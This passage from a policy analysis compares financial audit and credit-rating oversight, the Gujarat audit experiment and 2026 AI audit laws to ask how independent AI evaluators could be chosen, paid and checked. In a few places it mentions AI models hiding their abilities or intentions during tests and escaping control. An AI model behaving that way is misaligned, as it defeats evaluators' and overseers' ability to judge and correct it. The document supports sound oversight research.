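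Inspection also reduced the number of audit firms. DeFond and Lennox reported earlier, in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing listed companies after the act. The firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed, so investors probably lost little. AI evaluation, with only a few dozen organisations, could not withstand departures on that scale.

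### The leak to KPMG

Inspecting a sample of audits works only if the firm doesn't know in advance which ones will be chosen. In 2014 inspectors found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits they examined, a far higher share than at its rivals. The next year KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential information about which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, a former colleague still at the board, sent him more before joining KPMG herself. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, passed on lists of planned inspections in 2016 and 2017 while hoping for a job at the firm.

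KPMG partners used the 2016 list to recheck those files before the inspectors arrived. Early in 2017 a partner who learned of the newest list reported it, and the firm told the regulators and dismissed the people involved. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, partly for the leak and partly because its auditors had cheated on training tests. Four people pleaded guilty and a jury convicted two more. In 2023 prosecutors gave up the jury convictions because courts had narrowed the fraud laws, which no longer covered a regulator's confidential plans as property.

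All three leakers moved to KPMG or wanted to, so inspectors' employment contracts need waiting periods as much as evaluators' contracts do. An inspector of AI evaluators would have similar secrets, such as which tests it planned to rerun. An evaluator that knew which ones could clean up only those tests.

### Wirecard

Germany had an audit inspector, a securities regulator and a separate panel for checking company accounts, and none of them stopped Wirecard. The payments company joined Germany's main share index in 2018 and collapsed in June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Ernst & Young had approved its accounts for about a decade. Checking the cash required no difficult accounting judgment, since an auditor can ask a bank directly whether it holds a client's money.

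The *Financial Times* had published doubts about Wirecard for years. BaFin, the securities regulator, responded in early 2019 by banning bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the paper's journalists. It also asked the private accounts panel to examine Wirecard. The panel had about 15 staff, relied on companies' cooperation and by most accounts assigned mainly one person to the case. BaFin could not normally open its own examination until the panel had finished or the company refused to take part.

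The head of the audit inspectorate, Ralf Bose, later told a parliamentary committee that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into Ernst & Young's audits, and he lost his post. In 2023 the inspectorate fined Ernst & Young €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on public-interest companies as new audit clients. By then, a 2021 law had given BaFin stronger powers and ended the panel's role, replacing a system in which each body could assume that another was checking.

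### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

The PCAOB depends on the SEC and Congress much as evaluators depend on developers. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2017–2018 and removed its chairman in 2021, each time after a change of president. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed the board and moved its duties into the SEC. Supporters argued that one regulator could do both jobs for less. The Senate dropped the clause in June after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill that could pass by simple majority.

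The board survived, with new leadership and a smaller budget. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In August the board delayed its new standard on firms' quality controls by a year, to December 2026. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, 9 per cent less than in 2025, and roughly halved the chair's pay. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, as chairman, along with three other new members.

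The statute is intact, and firms still have to register and give inspectors access to their files. Published deficiency rates can't show whether inspectors will be as demanding under the new board, because a lower rate could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors. A compulsory fee protects inspectors from the companies that pay it, but not from the politicians who control the budget.

### How the US and the EU supervise rating agencies

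The SEC began to recognise certain rating agencies in 1975, when it wrote ratings into its capital rules for brokers, but for three decades it had no published procedure for deciding which agencies qualified. A 2006 law created a formal registration system and let the SEC inspect registered agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added the Office of Credit Ratings, which must examine every registered agency each year. Europe had no common supervision until 2009. Since July 2011, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has directly registered and supervised agencies across the EU.

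| | SEC's Office of Credit Ratings | ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The SEC's budget, which Congress approves | Fees on the supervised agencies |
| Inspections | Every registered agency, every year | Wherever it sees the most risk |
| Power over ratings | None over individual ratings or methods | None over individual ratings or methods |
| Example of a penalty | $49 million from six agencies in 2024, for failing to keep staff messages | €5.1 million from Fitch in 2019, for rating companies that had a large Fitch shareholder on their boards |

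Neither regulator may interfere with the substance of ratings. Legislators feared that official approval of a method would make every agency use it, and that governments would pressure agencies that rated them badly. American examiners therefore mostly check whether an agency follows its own published methods and manages its conflicts of interest. European law also requires agencies to use rigorous methods and test them against past defaults. An agency that faithfully applies a bad method can still pass most of these checks. S&P would probably have failed them for its adjustments to its CDO model, but not for its optimism about house prices.

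Evidence that tougher rules improved ratings is weak. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and raised more false alarms, while their downgrades gave investors less information. The act also made agencies easier to sue, so they may have become cautious more from fear of lawsuits than because of inspectors. AI evaluators could react the same way, since an evaluator that fears only the penalty for missing a danger has an incentive to call every model risky.

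### AI laws of 2026

In 2026 several American states passed laws about outside assessment of AI. Illinois requires audits without naming anyone to oversee the auditors. California will oversee auditors, but audits there are optional.

| Measure | Public body's role over evaluators | Duty on developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | None | Criteria due by January 2028 |
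| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers AI auditors and may investigate complaints | None | From January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | None named | Annual independent audit for large frontier developers | From January 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | None | Pilot, passed May 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | An under secretary licenses and oversees IVOs | Regular assessment of the largest developers | Bill, introduced July 2026 |

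SB 813 began as a more ambitious AI bill. According to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm. Later drafts weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then replaced the attorney general with a new safety commission. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission's auditors could also have assessed models against an "advanced safety standard".

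The bill Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes no commission, certification or shield. The agency must publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending one, and must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must report changes in its methods and in any funding that bears on its independence. In a lawsuit, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as evidence but does not decide the case.

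Its companion, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is closer to a licence. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls that state law requires for an AI system must first join the agency's registry. Registered auditors may not audit systems they helped to design, which is the same ban on self-review as in Sarbanes-Oxley. They also may not assign people who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the signed version only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit.

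The agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct and can remove an auditor from its register, though it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem. The law does not provide for scheduled inspections. Accounting firms that follow their profession's standards automatically meet most of the law's requirements, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them. An inspector that waits for complaints will mostly hear about auditors who were too strict, because developers have no reason to complain about lenient ones and outsiders cannot see the audit files.

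The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The yearly audit covers the developer's published safety framework and its reporting duties. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", and its report must assess the developer's internal controls, name the audit staff and disclose their conflicts. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

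The act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", but does not define the phrase. Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, because Anthropic invested in it. If the phrase covers only shares and debt, Accenture could audit Anthropic as long as neither holds the other's. If it also covers a shared business, their joint products would rule Accenture out. The act allows fees and does not mention consulting or the promise of future work, so an auditor could perhaps sell a developer the services that Sarbanes-Oxley, passed after Enron's collapse, bans auditors from selling to the public companies they audit. The clause probably does not cover METR's interest in keeping access to models, which isn't financial in the ordinary sense.

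Connecticut's pilot is smaller. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards, and that companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This is a weaker version of the legal benefit California dropped, and it gives companies a reason to seek out the most lenient IVO. With at most five IVOs, the pilot would be easy to inspect thoroughly.

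The federal bill would combine licensing of assessors with required assessments of developers. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, an under secretary would license and oversee IVOs, and companies could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Kalkar and colleagues say that this official would sit in the Commerce Department and that the largest developers would be assessed every six months. A violation that lasted the six months between assessments could therefore bring penalties of up to about $180 million, sixty times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent differing state rules, so it could displace the Illinois audit. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on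 23 July and no later action by early September.

An earlier draft from June would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Auditors have never had that much protection, even after Congress limited their liability in 1995. An evaluator that nobody can sue for carelessness has only its reputation and its licence to lose, so the licensing body would have to do more to keep it careful.

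### What an inspector of AI evaluators would need

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They also want AI companies, insurers, investors and philanthropists to pay for published studies of how good existing audits are, which could begin without a law. The new body could copy the PCAOB's structure fairly easily, but matching its effect on audits would be harder because the PCAOB started with several things that AI evaluation lacks.

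A public board inspecting AI evaluators would lack an established standard to apply. The PCAOB could adopt the profession's existing auditing rules in 2003 and begin inspecting against them at once. Illinois asks for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants wrote for financial statements and which contain nothing about whether a model hides its abilities during tests. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. For some time an AI inspector will therefore resemble the SEC's ratings office, checking whether evaluators did what they said they would do. It could still usefully compare METR's working notes with its published conclusions, or check whether a developer's comments changed a draft, without settling how to measure the risk of a model escaping control.

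Inspectors also have to be able to judge the work. The PCAOB recruits experienced auditors from a profession of hundreds of thousands. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates even for the Illinois audits, because ordinary auditors lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers lack audit experience or the required independence. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. An inspector would have to recruit from the same people as the evaluators and developers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skills the way forensic laboratories test their own, for instance by giving several teams the same problem with a known answer. An inspector could plant a dangerous ability in a small model and see which evaluators find it. This would measure accuracy directly,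 which the PCAOB has never been able to do because nobody can plant a known fraud in a listed company to test its auditors.

The Illinois act's weakest point is the state's access to auditors' work. Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and forbid them to copy, keep or remove material. PCAOB inspectors read working papers that audit firms must keep for seven years, whereas after an Illinois audit the papers that would support the verdict might exist only at the developer. The state has a right to the report on request, but only with the developer's redactions. AB 1405 does better by requiring registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years, though it probably does not cover an auditor who checks only compliance with Illinois law.

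Developers reasonably fear leaks, since each additional reader adds risk, and the KPMG case shows that regulators leak too. If developers had to preserve everything the auditor saw, the inspector could read the files at the developer's premises under the same restrictions as the auditor. Illinois already makes developers keep unredacted audit reports for as long as a model is in use plus five years, and extending that duty to the auditor's notes would add little to their burden.

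### Whether a state that can police verifiers needs them

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objects to licensing private verifiers. He argues that officials who understand AI well enough to tell good verifiers from bad could assess the developers themselves. If officials lack that understanding, developers will drift towards lenient verifiers, which the licence will make look respectable. Weil favours holding developers liable for harm, backed by compulsory insurance. He also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues that proposes an auditor of auditors, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

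Checking a sample of audits takes far less effort than doing all of them. The PCAOB spends about $400 million a year, while listed companies pay their auditors well over $10 billion, so inspection costs less than four cents per dollar of auditing. Even if a state could not hire enough accountants to do every audit, as Carter warned in 1933, it could still hire enough to read one file in twenty.

That reply is much weaker for frontier AI, because there are so few audits to inspect. If six developers each have one audit a year, an inspector who read one file in twenty would open one about every three years. To deter anyone, the inspector would have to read most of the files, and reading them properly would take people nearly as skilled as the evaluators. Weil's question is then a fair one. Britain already has a public institute that tests frontier models, but it had no legal power to insist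 when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September.

Private verifiers would still have some advantages over officials. They can pay higher salaries than a government department, and several of them can try different methods, whereas a single agency might settle on one that misses something. A government would also find them harder to silence if it buys from the developers or wants those developers to win a race with another country. A new administration can quickly remake a public body, as happened to the PCAOB in 2025. These are reasons to keep outside evaluators alongside a capable public institute, which could rerun some of their tests and compare the results. They are not reasons to rely on a registry run by officials who can't judge the work.

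The case for licensed verifiers is stronger for everyday AI tools than for frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to assess the tools that ordinary organisations use, such as software that screens job applicants. In one survey they cite, 91 per cent of North American respondents said that their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. A state could not examine all of those systems itself, but it could license firms to do so and inspect a sample of their work, as the PCAOB does with audits. These tools are also easier to test in a standard way, because a screening tool's decisions can be compared with what happened to past applicants. SB 813 and AB 1405 suit this market better than they suit the half a dozen companies that keep their frontier models secret.

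## Taking the choice of assessor away from the company that pays

Illinois will require frontier developers to hire an auditor, and California will keep a register of auditors, but in both states the developer still picks the firm and signs the contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both of California's auditor laws, sees those contracts as a possible conflict of interest. Governor Newsom has asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and on what counts as an adequate audit. A state could settle both questions and still let developers choose their evaluators.

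An assessed company usually both chooses and pays its assessor, but the two roles can be separated. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and other financial firms, can require an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", to review a firm. Sometimes the authority appoints the expert and sometimes the firm does, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the firm pays in either case.

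The earlier example of an auditor with a $10 million client suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. Leniency was worth $3 million to that auditor because it cut the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. If an independent fund paid but the company still picked the auditor, a strict auditor could lose the work, so leniency would still be worth $3 million. If the company paid but an outside body appointed the auditor for a fixed term, the company could not dismiss the auditor, and leniency would earn nothing. In practice, a company that pays but does not choose the auditor can still haggle over the fee, pay late or offer other business, so there is some reason to change both.

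| | The assessed company chooses | Someone else chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed company pays | Ordinary audits and credit ratings; Accenture at Anthropic | Audits of most English councils |
| Someone else pays | METR at Anthropic | Ratings that investors buy; the Gujarat experiment |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

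Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator. The scheme already had safeguards like those in finance. Audit teams needed new certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

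Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old system and reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

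The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to file these audits in the regions around two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and chose 233 at random for a new one, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
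3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, without warning and typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings agreed with the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

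Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to pass without looking odd. The new system removed most of the false reports.

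| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings below the legal limit, all pollutants: auditors' share minus back-checkers' share | 29 points | about 5 points |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. Its staff and equipment were the same in both cases, so the terms of the work, rather than the arrival of more honest firms, must explain most of the difference.

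About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old one, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they thought the high readings were genuine.

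### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The researchers introduced the changes as one package because 473 plants were too few to test each change in its own group. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still picked them, the plants would look for lenient ones. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe. If plants kept the choice, back-checks would have to deter auditors enough to outweigh the business they could gain from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory tests would still have to invent the results.

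Two findings give some idea of the separate effects. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports from the other plants showed no such jump. The researchers did not randomise when accuracy pay began, so something else at the turn of the year could have caused the jump. Late in the experiment, audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the old system after the colleges had back-checked one of the firms' clients. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the risk of a check can improve an audit even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

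The higher fee probably did more to cover the cost of proper measurement than to reward honesty. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, but taking the measurements properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more.

The central pool is the least tested part. The researchers had raised the money, so the study cannot show whether factories would accept a compulsory charge, or whether they would gain influence over a fund that depended on them. The experiment also took place under a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. Even with that threat, around three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not clearly change this.

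Back-checks would only partly work for AI evaluations. A college can measure the same chimney ten days later by a standard method, and a second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's questions about nerve agents and compare the answers. The team could not check a judgment about whether a model is hiding its intentions this way, because there is no agreed way to measure that. The auditors in Gujarat were also inventing data on a large scale. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this, so a similar reform would probably have less false reporting to remove.

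### The American plan to assign rating agencies

In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment that would have taken the choice of rating agency away from issuers while still requiring them to pay. The amendment, by the Democrat Al Franken and the Republican Roger Wicker, would have created a board under the SEC, with a majority of members from the investment industry, to assign an agency to each new structured finance security for its first rating. The board could have used a lottery, a rotation or a method that considered each agency's record. Issuers could have bought further ratings from any agency they liked.

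If agencies had been assigned to securities, an agency that refused to give a AAA rating would still have been paid, so the banker's usual threat to go elsewhere would have been much weaker. But assignment would not have corrected the mistaken assumptions about house prices that all the large agencies shared.

Negotiators from the two houses replaced Franken's amendment with section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave the SEC two years to study the idea. The SEC then had to set up an assignment system, using his version unless it found a better one, but only as far as it judged a rule necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a round table, which took place in May 2013. The SEC has never adopted an assignment system.

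Some of the objections were serious. An agency with guaranteed work has less reason to improve its methods, and a lottery among three agencies sends a third of the work to the worst of them. A board could favour agencies with better records, but the defaults that reveal a bad rating may take years to happen. Investors might also have treated an assigned rating as officially approved, and too much trust in ratings had already been part of the problem. These objections are stronger reasons to combine assignment with checks on quality, as the researchers in Gujarat did, than to leave the choice with issuers.

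### When investors pay

Investors could also buy the ratings themselves, as they did before 1970. A few small agencies kept this model, so researchers can compare it with the issuer-pays model. Han Xia (2014) examined S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover them. Afterwards, S&P's ratings followed credit risk more closely, and its rating changes gave the market more new information. Xia thought S&P had become more worried about its reputation. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite effect on ratings when Fitch, an issuer-paid agency, expanded. Competition from an agency that issuers do not pay may therefore improve an established agency's ratings, even if issuers still pay the established agency.

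Other comparisons have had similar results. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) cites a study which found that Moody's reacted to bad news more slowly than Rapid Ratings, an agency funded by investors' subscriptions.

Investors do not always want accurate ratings, however. American insurers must hold less capital against bonds with better ratings, so an insurer gains from a bond that pays high interest and still has a good rating. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* summarises research by Nima Fazeli of the Paris School of Business, who compared Egan-Jones with Moody's on bonds that both had rated. Egan-Jones gave better ratings than Moody's to the bonds with higher yields, and the gap was wider where a better rating could move a bond into a category with lower capital requirements. A sincere belief that the market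 was too pessimistic about those bonds would not explain why the gap widened at the regulatory boundaries. Fazeli concludes that rules that depend on ratings can inflate them regardless of who pays for the ratings.

Investor payment also has mixed results in economic theory. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh model a rating agency whose effort nobody else can observe, so its pay has to depend on its rating and on how the investment turns out. The agency works less and makes more mistakes when the issuer orders the rating than when investors do. But investors also order ratings that are not worth their cost. For example, if everyone already believes a project is sound, a $200,000 rating might save investors only $50,000 in expected losses, which wastes $150,000 even if the rating is accurate. Which arrangement is better overall depends on what people believed about the project beforehand.

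The same model suggests a drawback of paying agencies for accuracy. An agency that loses income when its first grade proves wrong will be slow to admit the mistake, but one that gets paid anyway has less reason to be careful with that first grade. The model leaves out ratings shopping, the most common complaint about issuer payment, so it probably understates the case against having issuers pay.

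*The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) identifies a different drawback of making investors pay. In its model, an agency can learn about a company's underlying prospects and about how hard its managers work. Investors who trade on a rating want to know about the prospects. A manager who expects to sell shares will pay for a rating that also reflects effort, because the effort then raises the share price. Managers therefore work harder when the company buys the rating. The result is similar in a version for credit ratings, where the rating affects the terms on which a company can refinance its debt. If the model is right, forcing investors to pay would remove a useful incentive, although a regulator could restore some of it by requiring every rating to cover the managers' conduct.

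In AI, the closest equivalent to investors is the businesses that use the models. They would pay to learn whether a model does its job well, but they have less reason to pay for tests of harm to other people. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, contrasts their position with that of shoppers who buy products tested by Underwriters Laboratories, which charges manufacturers for its tests. Shoppers want safe toasters because a bad one could burn down their own houses, so manufacturers have a reason to pay for rigorous tests. But a company whose AI agent breaks into somebody else's network may suffer no harm itself. Having users pay would therefore suit tests of reliability better than tests for catastrophic risk.

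### English councils and the shortage of auditors

English councils pay their auditors, but most do not choose them. A public body, the Audit Commission, made the appointments until it closed in 2015. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the councils' national association, then took over. A council may hire its own auditor instead, but nearly all use PSAA, which also sets a scale of fees.

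PSAA's 2017 tender drew low bids, and PSAA cut standard fees by 23 per cent. The work then became harder because the audit regulator demanded closer checks of property and pension values. The firms also could not find enough staff who understood councils. By the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished 5 of the 467 audits for the previous financial year. More than 900 audits were outstanding in total, some several years old. PSAA warned councils to expect total fees to rise by about 150 per cent under the next contracts. The government eventually set dates by which auditors had to issue their reports even if they had not finished their work. Hundreds of councils received a "disclaimer", a statement that the auditor lacked the evidence to give an opinion.

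Central appointment kept councils from shopping for a lenient auditor, but it could not increase the supply of auditors. A central buyer also has great power over the price, and if it pays too little, it can drive firms out of the whole market at once. In Gujarat, the researchers based the fee on the cost of the work, and audit firms offered to do more audits than the experiment needed.

AI evaluation would start with a shortage of evaluators. One proposal would make the US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff. An unfinished English audit at least ends in a public disclaimer, but under the AI proposal a developer could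 release its model after an unfinished evaluation just as it could after a good one.

### Four proposals for AI

Anthropic has said that long-term funding for outside evaluators should come from a pooled fund or government, although it pays Accenture directly. The main proposals differ in how much say developers would keep in choosing their evaluators.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who could capture it | Law it needs |
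|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund's administrator | Developers, with some donations | The largest contributors | None to begin with |
| Compulsory fund | A committee under a fund administrator | Developers, later also companies that use AI | Politicians, or a small circle of evaluators | A law to make companies pay and admit evaluators |
| Federal research centres | The Defense Department | Taxpayers | Security agencies | None, but it needs public money |
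| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, which the developer chooses | Developers, through premiums | Developers looking for a lax insurer | A law requiring cover |

#### A voluntary fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. AI companies would pay into the fund, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie modeled the fund on the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers.

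One proposal was for each company to contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays for its audit. A company that spent $200 billion would pay $100 million. The formula would undercharge a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company, because rent is not capital spending. Basing the contribution on all spending on computing would solve that.

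Finding qualified staff would probably be harder than finding the money. If six developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million. A team of twelve at each developer, costing $400,000 a person, would use about $29 million of that. But the teams would need 72 people able to do the work, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund would struggle to penalize a company that could stop contributing. If one company supplied a third of the money, the administrator might hesitate to send it the strictest evaluator.

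Paying several years in advance would weaken that threat. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what people may post on its platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, and separate trustees must consent before a board member's contract can end early. An AI developer that had paid for five years could not punish a bad report in the second year. It could still refuse to pay for a sixth year, and the Oversight Board depends on Meta to top up the trust.

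#### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose legally requiring companies to pay for evaluation in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their systems need and how difficult it is. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would assign and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues cite American drug regulation as a precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines, but they do not choose the reviewers.

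Evaluators would submit a test plan with each bid. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject bids that fell short on skill or security before comparing prices. That order could help avoid the low bids that hurt English council audits. Where several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not propose an evaluator itself.

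The administrator would pay evaluators for reaching agreed stages and following their plans, and would not see the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more faults. Unlike the Gujarat scheme, this would not pay for accuracy, which makes sense where nobody knows the right answer. Its weakness is that an evaluator who carefully carried out a poor plan would earn the full fee, although quality reviews would affect later assignments. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat. These repeat tests are the closest thing in the proposals to Gujarat's back-checks.

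Under a compulsory fund, evaluators who now worry about offending half a dozen developers would worry about offending one administrator, with no other large customer to turn to. The committee's experts would probably come from the same small research community as the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want a public body to approve the fund's budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, which would expose the fund to the same political pressure as the PCAOB. Random assignment would also make little difference where only one or two evaluators have the necessary skill, as may be true of some biological tests.

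Neither type of fund would do much for METR, which already takes no fees from developers but has no right of access to them. Kalkar and colleagues would have an arbitrator settle disputes about access, but developers could ignore the fund's assignments unless the arbitrator's decisions were binding. A state could also choose the assessor itself without creating a fund, following the Financial Conduct Authority's example. Illinois could amend its law so that the attorney general picked the auditor from a list of qualified firms and the developer paid. The amendment would also have to require the developer to admit the chosen firm.

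#### Federal research centres

The federal government could also assign testing to laboratories it already funds. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes this for the classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities that Executive Order 14409 sets up. Developers take part voluntarily. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government may ask for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected partners.

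The director of the National Security Agency now both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would assign the testing to research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the director would still make the final decision. The centres do not depend on developers for income because their contracts limit outside work. As a starting point, the memo suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

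This arrangement gives developers little financial influence and relies on existing contracts, so it would be relatively quick to start. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market. However, the centres would depend on the same security agencies that may want to use the models. Their reports would be classified, so outsiders could not check whether the centres had been too lenient or too harsh. A developer that disliked the process could also decline to take part.

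#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require each frontier developer to insure itself against harm its systems caused to others. Developers could still choose their insurer, but the insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and lose the customer to a rival if it exaggerated it. The insurer could hire the same evaluators that developers hire now, but they would be working for a client that wanted an accurate opinion.

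Weil finds precedents in older industries. Fire insurers backed the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was new and they had to pay for burned buildings. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars. Insurers also covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before there was any record of losses. AI insurers would charge more to developers whose systems were hard to examine, which would give developers a reason to let evaluators in. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging AI models.

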